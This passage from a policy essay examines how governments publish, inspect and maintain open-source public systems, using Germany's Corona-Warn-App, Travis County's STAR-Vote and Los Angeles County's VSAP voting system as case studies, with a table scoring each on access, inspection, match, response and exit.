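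Researchers who want to hold a vendor to account could use the same tools to rebuild the code of a closed device. The result would not be an open design, because the vendor would still own the copyright and its licence might forbid the work. The rebuilt code would also lack the programmers' notes on why a rule is there. Still, a defendant's expert who has a breath tester but no source code is in a better position than five years ago.

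### Publishing later, publishing less and paying for repairs

An agency can delay publication, for example by releasing each version 90 days after it goes into service, which gives it time to find and fix flaws in the code. The delay hurts people who need to know what the system is doing now. If a firm updates its software every month, the latest published version will always be about three updates old. Delay works much better for rules that people can game. A tax office can publish last year's thresholds once it has replaced them, and researchers can then check whether they singled out any group unfairly.

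A short delay before publishing is sensible even for ordinary repairs, because a published repair points attackers to the flaw in every copy that has not yet been repaired. An agency that runs the software on its own servers can install the repair and then publish it the same day. An agency with a sensor in each of 200 sewage works may need several weeks to install it.

The public loses less when keys and configuration are withheld. GDS tells teams never to put passwords or keys in any repository, public or private, and to leave out internal addresses, administrators' entry points and security thresholds if publishing them would help an attacker. This advice closely follows Kerckhoffs, and following it would have prevented the Planning Inspectorate's leak.

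Letting a vendor withhold its "configuration" can weaken oversight, because the word can cover policy decisions as well as security settings. A programmer may keep the number of wrong passwords that locks an account in the same file as the virus level that triggers a flu warning. If the vendor withholds the whole file, it also hides the warning level, which is the number the doctor most wants to see. The contract should therefore list the settings the vendor may withhold and require it to publish all the others. The vendor can also publish a fingerprint of the file, so that an auditor bound by confidentiality can later confirm which withheld values were in force.

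The other option is to publish code only when someone is paid to repair it. GDS's minimum standard includes a named owner, a monitored address for reports, automatic scanning for known flaws and agreed deadlines for serious repairs. This condition makes sense because publication does most harm where repairs are slow and attackers have more time to exploit flaws. But if funding is only a condition for publishing, an agency can avoid publishing by not paying for repairs, and keep running the neglected system with its code private. GDS closes this loophole by applying the standard to the service itself, so a team that cannot maintain a system safely must fix or retire it, and making the code private does not count as a fix.

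An agency may have to retire a system suddenly. In October 2026 the British government ordered dozens of official websites offline after warnings about a flaw (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). A government can do without some websites for a week, but people still need their benefits paid, so money for repairs matters most for systems an agency cannot switch off.

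The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a firmer rule for vendors than the British guidance does. Since 11 September 2026 it has required makers of digital products to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Kimmich and John note that the act mostly does not cover code that public bodies publish, because they do not sell it. Officials who receive the early warning may also keep it confidential.

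The health ministry would do best to publish the program, the model and the warning thresholds, keep the sensors' keys secret, and pay the firm to repair serious flaws within days. If the firm wants to close part of the code, someone outside both the ministry and the firm should approve the request and set an expiry date. The ministry should also publish a list of the closed parts and their expiry dates, so that the doctor can ask about any that stay closed too long.

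## Three public systems that were meant to be open

Few governments have tried to follow all three rules in one project. Germany, Travis County in Texas and Los Angeles County each set out to build an open system, but Germany skipped the tender, Travis County dropped its open design when nobody offered to build all of it, and Los Angeles County has not yet published its code.

### Germany's Corona-Warn-App

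In April 2020 Germany wanted a phone app that would warn people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Phones can detect each other by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, but something has to work out who was near whom. In a centralised protocol, a government server does this and can therefore learn about people's contacts. A decentralised protocol leaves the work to the phones:

1. Each phone makes a random secret key every day and uses it to generate short codes, which change every 10 to 20 minutes. It broadcasts the current code.
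2. Nearby phones store the codes they hear, with the time and the signal strength.
3. Someone who tests positive can upload her daily keys for the past two weeks.
4. Every phone downloads these keys, recalculates the codes and compares them with the ones it heard. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

The server receives random keys from infected people but no information about whom they met. A team led from the Swiss university EPFL published a protocol of this kind, DP-3T, that April, and other cryptographers publicly examined it for weaknesses. The German government at first preferred a centralised protocol, which supporters said would give epidemiologists better data. About 300 researchers warned in an open letter that such systems could be repurposed for surveillance, and on 26 April the government switched to the decentralised approach.

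Apple and Google had also narrowed the choice. iPhones restrict how ordinary apps can use Bluetooth in the background. The two companies built the matching into their own phone software and offered it to health authorities, but only for decentralised apps. England first tried an app that did not use this system. In trials it recognised 75% of nearby Android phones and 4% of iPhones, and the government abandoned it in June. It is therefore hard to say whether Germany switched to a decentralised design because of the open debate or because of the iPhone's restrictions.

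The government gave the work to SAP and Deutsche Telekom without a tender. According to Deutsche Telekom, the joint team started at the end of April, with advice from two research organisations, Fraunhofer and CISPA. The app came out in mid-June, after 50 days. SAP reported that the code had been visible on GitHub throughout, that more than 109,000 visitors had viewed it and that about 7,250 "community and project members" had taken part. The 7,250 figure seems to include the project's own staff. As in Swiss Post's public tests, visitor counts are weaker evidence of inspection than confirmed flaws.

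That autumn an outsider, Alvaro Muñoz of GitHub's security lab, found that an attacker could run commands on the server that received infected people's keys. The server checked each upload and, when a check failed, copied part of the upload into an error message. Another component then treated text in that message as instructions. The developers fixed the flaw. The protocol had already limited the possible damage, because the server held no record of who had met whom.

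Outsiders could not read the code for Apple's and Google's part in the same way. Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin measured what data phones running several European apps sent out (*Contact Tracing App Privacy*, 2020). The apps shared little, but Google Play Services, the closed software they relied on, contacted Google roughly every 20 minutes and sent details such as the phone's serial number and the owner's email address. In 2021 the research firm AppCensus found that Google's part also wrote contact codes into a log that some preinstalled apps could read.

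Leith and Farrell also tested the German app's distance settings with phones on a Dublin tram. About half the pairs of phones were within two metres, but the German settings produced no warnings. The test was small, using only one tram, and metal carriages reflect radio signals. Still, two researchers in Ireland could run the test only because Germany had published its settings.

### What the missing tender cost

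The Health Ministry later disclosed the app's costs, some of which were lower than expected, but members of parliament criticised how it had awarded the contracts, according to TelcoTitans' *Government comes clean on SAP–T Systems corona app costs*. The total eventually reached about €150 million, Basic Tutorials reported. Nobody knows what a competitor would have charged, but if the 7% premium that lone bidders charge in European tenders applied here, the extra cost would be about €10 million. The actual premium could be higher, since SAP and Telekom knew they had no rival, or lower, if they accepted a smaller profit for a prestigious job.

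A tender would also have added 25 days to a 50-day project, not counting the time needed to evaluate the bids. Under EU rules, even an accelerated tender normally gives firms 15 days to bid and losing bidders another 10 to object.

This was a good reason to skip the tender in April 2020, but a weak one a year later. The original contract ran for one year with two options to renew. By the first renewal, the code had been public for about a year under a free licence, so another firm could have studied it and bid to maintain the app. The government could have started quickly and still held a competition for the later work, which included running the servers and hotlines. Instead, it kept the same suppliers until the app stopped issuing warnings in 2023.

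### STAR-Vote in Travis County

Travis County, which includes Austin, had used voting machines from the local firm Hart InterCivic since 2001. The machines cost roughly $7 million, according to KUT's *What Happened When One Texas County Tried To Build A Cheap, Open-Source...*, and they left no paper record that a voter could check. The county clerk, Dana DeBeauvoir, asked academics to help design a replacement called STAR-Vote, short for secure, transparent, auditable and reliable. The county planned to own and run the system, using open-source software that others could share (The Texas Tribune, 2014).

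The designers set out the method in a 2013 paper. The voter chooses candidates on a screen. The machine encrypts the vote and prints the choices on paper, which she checks and puts in a ballot box. She takes home a receipt with a fingerprint of the encrypted vote. After the election, the county publishes all the encrypted votes with a proof of the total, so anyone can check the count without seeing how she voted. Officials also compare a random sample of the paper ballots with the electronic records.

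A voter who distrusts the machine can cancel her ballot after the machine has encrypted it and vote again. The county later decrypts the cancelled vote in public, which shows whether the machine recorded what she chose. The machine can't predict which ballots voters will cancel. If it alters 2% of votes, 100 of these checks have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one altered vote. Voters would not have to know which program the machine was running, so these checks partly substitute for a matching build.

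Travis County had hoped to choose a winning bidder by the end of 2014 but did not issue its request for proposals until late 2016 (Travis County, 2017). The 12-page paper had grown into a 200-page plan, according to The Austin Chronicle. The county divided the work into five modules and let firms bid jointly. It received 12 bids, but no combination of them made a complete system.

In October 2017, DeBeauvoir told the county commissioners that the main problem was her wish for an open-source system, which suppliers did not want to build (Austin Monitor, 2017). Her explanation makes economic sense. Suppose the software costs $15 million to write and certify. A firm that keeps the code to itself can recover this by charging 30 counties $500,000 each. If the code is free, the other 29 counties can use it without paying the firm, which must then recover most of the $15 million from Travis County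 or earn it by selling support. Fifteen million dollars is twice what the county had paid for its whole previous system. The plan also called for ordinary commercial equipment, so the supplier could not expect to make up the difference by selling special machines.

Openness can't be the whole explanation, though, because 12 bidders did respond. Dividing the system into five modules made it harder to get a complete set of bids. If each module had a 90% chance of attracting a usable bid, independently of the rest, the chance of getting usable bids for all five would be only 59%. Someone also had to make the modules work together, get the result certified and take the blame if an election went wrong. STAR-Vote's cryptography was new to most suppliers. The county's tender history doesn't show how much each of these causes mattered, because the county changed several things at once in its next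 attempt.

*Second time's the charm* (Pagano, 2017) reported that this attempt began on 9 November 2017. The county then abandoned the open-source plan and signed with Election Systems & Software, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *OSV State of the Art Brief for TAC Review* (2019). The same company had accepted North Carolina's source code rules when Diebold left the state. Suppliers evidently find it much easier to accept a confidential review than to give their code away.

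DeBeauvoir later told Government Technology that STAR-Vote had influenced the market to offer the paper records her voters wanted. It may have helped, although many other buyers also wanted paper records because they worried about foreign interference after 2016. Reporting Texas' *Travis County Clerk’s Dream Voting System Gains New Life* (2019) describes a revival of STAR-Vote's ideas through the Defense Department. Josh Benaloh, one of STAR-Vote's designers, later developed similar methods at Microsoft, which released them as free software called ElectionGuard. In 2022 Hart, the firm whose machines STAR-Vote was meant to replace, tried ElectionGuard in an Idaho election.

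### Los Angeles builds its own machine

Los Angeles County began work on a new voting system in 2009. According to the county's *Voting Solutions for All People Final Report*, parts of the old one used technology from the 1960s, and no supplier had anything suitable for almost six million registered voters. The county paid the design firm IDEO to work out what the voting machine should be like, then looked for a company to make it. Thirteen firms answered a request for information in April 2017. Three qualified for the tender, and two submitted full bids.

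In June 2018 Los Angeles County chose Smartmatic, an international election technology firm. The contract is worth up to $282 million and runs to March 2027, with options to extend it to 2033 (Los Angeles County, 2018). That is about $50 for each registered voter. At the same rate, Travis County, with fewer than 800,000 voters, could have offered nearly $40 million.

The result is called Voting Solutions for All People, or VSAP. A voter makes her choices on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that separate scanners count. The county owns the source code, and nobody else uses the system, according to Verified Voting's *Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP)*.

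County and state officials announced in August 2018 that the counting software was the first "publicly-owned, open-source election tally system" certified under California's standards. When Chris Jerdonek, a San Francisco elections commissioner, asked for the code, the county refused, saying that the law prohibited disclosure, that the records concerned a public agency's information technology, and that the public interest favoured secrecy. Open Source Initiative's *California's First Open Source Election System* objected that all three reasons contradicted the "open-source" label. The county's other claim, that it used "open-source technology", was easier to defend but meant little, because about 96% of software contains some open-source code, as the mailing-list post *Update on La County* pointed out.

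### A promise that waits for a rule

When California approved a new version of VSAP in October 2020, it gave Los Angeles County a year to plan how to make the code "available and open". The county's *VSAP Open Source Preliminary, Conditional Implementation Plan* (2021) proposed to put the county's own code on GitHub in stages, starting with the web tools and ending with the voting machine. Readers would first have to give their name, organisation and purpose. The county had not chosen a licence and said it might write a proprietary one, which could leave the code source-available rather than open source.

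The plan also made publication conditional on California deciding how to certify open voting software, whether other places could rely on Los Angeles's approval, and whether the county would be liable if the code caused trouble elsewhere. The county needed to check the licences of components that other companies had written.

In March 2022 the California Secretary of State (2022) replied with a new condition that the county must update its plan within 12 months of the state issuing open-source regulations. The county's deadline would therefore not start until the state acted. The condition also required only a revised plan and set no date for releasing the code. It was still in force in September 2025, according to an approval letter from a state official, Ando (2025). California has rules that require a public code repository for pilot voting systems (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 20687*), but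 VSAP is in full use, so these may not be the regulations the county is waiting for.

The state has published approvals, test reports and operating procedures for VSAP going back to 2018. The California Secretary of State's official list, *How to Vote using the Los Angeles County VSAP 2.0 System*, contains no source code, and the county does not appear to have released any.

The county can't repair the system quickly, which makes publishing the code riskier. This is a better argument for caution than the three it gave Jerdonek. The county applied for approval of version 4.0 in January 2025 and received it on 11 March 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26058*). Testers found missing security patches and expired certificates, which the county promised to deal with in the next release. However, the state can approve small changes separately, no part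 of the voting system connects to the internet, and officials recount the paper ballots from 1% of precincts by hand. The web tools carry less risk than the counting software, and the county had planned to publish them first.

In Government Technology's *Are Open Source Elections More Secure?*, Dean Logan, who runs the county's elections, worries instead that somebody could damage trust in the vote by creating a false impression of a security risk. That is a fair concern, since people do spread false stories about voting machines. But secrecy doesn't stop such stories, and it prevents independent experts from checking the code to refute them.

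### Inspection without publication

The state hires outsiders to examine VSAP's code. For version 4.0, the testing company SLI Compliance read the code and compiled the official copy, according to the California Secretary of State's *Los Angeles County Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP 4.0) Staff Report* (2026). Logan says the county also has to deposit its code before each election and certify a fingerprint of the software, so that the state can compare the two. This is a stronger check on the installed program than most published software gets, but the public has to trust the state to carry it out.

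SLI found 335 places where comments explaining the code were missing or unfinished. In its 2022 approval, the state had told the county to correct all such comments in the next version. The testers considered the omissions harmless, and the state approved version 4.0 despite them. That was probably sensible, but it shows that a condition in an approval letter does not guarantee a repair. Anyone can discover this lapse by comparing two published documents.

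Some faults can be found without the source code. Verified Voting points out that after the voter has checked her ballot, it passes back under the printer on its way to the ballot box. The printer head is supposed to be raised, but a hacked machine could lower it and change her choices without her knowing.

The county owns the code but still depends on Smartmatic. In June 2026, Logan's *Notice of Intent to Issue Work Orders #26-006 Exceeding $300,000* (2026) announced another $4.8 million of work for the company over the following year. The work includes support for 31,100 voting machines and training for county staff, which Logan says will reduce dependence on vendors. The county has already shown that it can divide the work, since another firm, Digital Foundry, helped develop the counting software.

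Federal prosecutors allege that Smartmatic overcharged the county for machines and put the extra money into a "slush fund" for bribes (Ellis and Winton, 2024, *Maker of voting machines had 'slush fund,' feds allege*). They added further allegations in 2025 (The Guardian, 2025, *New allegations against Smartmatic executive in company’s voting machine contract*). Smartmatic denies wrongdoing. If the overcharging happened, an outsider would have needed the invoices and the losing bidder's prices to detect it, because the source code would not have shown it.

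### How the projects score

| Condition | Corona-Warn-App | STAR-Vote | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly met: the developers published the app and server code, but Google and Apple controlled the layer below | Partly met: the designers published the method, but nobody built the full system | Partly met: the state publishes test reports, but nobody has released the code |
| Inspection | Met: an outsider found a serious server flaw | Partly met: experts could study the design, but had no finished program to test | Partly met: a state-hired laboratory reads the code, but the public can't |
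| Match | Partly met: outsiders could compile the app, but could not verify the phone makers' software | Untested: the design included checks, but no election used them | Partly met: the state can compare fingerprints, but the public can't repeat the check |
| Response | Met for the app: the developers repaired the server flaw | Untested: there was no working system to repair | Partly met: the state can set conditions, but approved a version that missed one |
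| Exit | Partly met: another firm could take over the app, but not the iPhone's Bluetooth functions | Untested: county ownership would have helped, but no supplier was in place to replace | Partly met: the county owns the code, but still relies on Smartmatic |

The German app scores best, even though it was the only one of the three that the government awarded without a tender. Its developers had to publish from the start, while Los Angeles left publication until after the system was in use. The app was also a much easier case, because a faulty version could miss a warning but not change the result of an election, and the developers could release a new version within days.

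### Paying for the design separately

Travis County's experience suggests that strict openness terms can deter firms that a government needs as bidders. One remedy is to pay for the software separately from its operation. A government pays a firm the full cost of writing the program and getting it certified, and publishes the code. It then holds a second tender for machines, installation and support. Firms can bid on this without having written their own voting system.

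Travis County separated the design from the construction, but it could offer bidders only a detailed plan, and they would still have had to write the software. Los Angeles County also designed its system first and then paid for development. It may have kept its two bidders partly because its openness terms were vague. The county still had no licence in 2021, so the firms that bid in 2018 probably did not have to accept a fixed date for publication.

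The cost is easier to afford if several buyers share it. The hypothetical $15 million would come to about $19 a voter in a county of 800,000 voters, but less than $2 if ten such counties split it. Each county would prefer to wait for the others to pay, so the money may have to come from a state or national government.

Free code also needs a supplier. Juan Gilbert, the university professor who developed the accessible voting system Prime III, released it as open source in 2015. When Government Technology wrote about it, only one county was using it, and Gilbert said suppliers had shown little interest. The non-profit VotingWorks is a more hopeful example, because it publishes its code and earns money by selling voting machines and support. However, it was founded only after Travis County's tender had failed.

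### Tendering after the emergency

In an emergency, a government can award a short contract without competition and start preparing a tender at once. The first contract should require the firm to publish the code and help a successor, and should have no renewal options that make it easy to delay the tender. A government can also choose a pool of suppliers before it needs them. Los Angeles has done this for VSAP support since 2022, with approved vendors competing for individual orders.

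The later tender may be slow. In May 2026 Telekom and SAP won a competition to build an AI platform for the German government, but the project could go ahead only after Google and the software firm adesso withdrew complaints about the award, according to T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026). The emergency supplier therefore has to keep the old system running while rivals dispute the award, and the first contract should set a price for that period.

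### An open app on a closed phone

Switzerland's law on its contact-tracing app required the source code for every component to be published. In June 2020 the researchers Serge Vaudenay and Martin Vuagnoux pointed out that Apple's and Google's software did much of the tracing and that its code was not public. The Swiss and German governments could set any terms in their contracts with the developers of their apps, but they could not set terms for Apple and Google this way, because neither company was bidding for a contract.

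In December 2020, volunteers released an Android version of the German app that replaced Google's closed layer with free software. They could do this because the app's licence let them change it and Google and Apple had published the rules for exchanging codes. Few people installed this version, but it proved that the closed layer could be replaced. iPhone owners could not do the same because Apple controlled the Bluetooth functions that a substitute would need.

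A single ministry has little bargaining power against a phone maker, so this problem probably needs legislation. The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires Apple to let other companies' products work with many iPhone functions free of charge. In another pandemic, the act might give an app developer a legal claim to use Bluetooth in the background, but it would not give anyone the right to read Apple's code.
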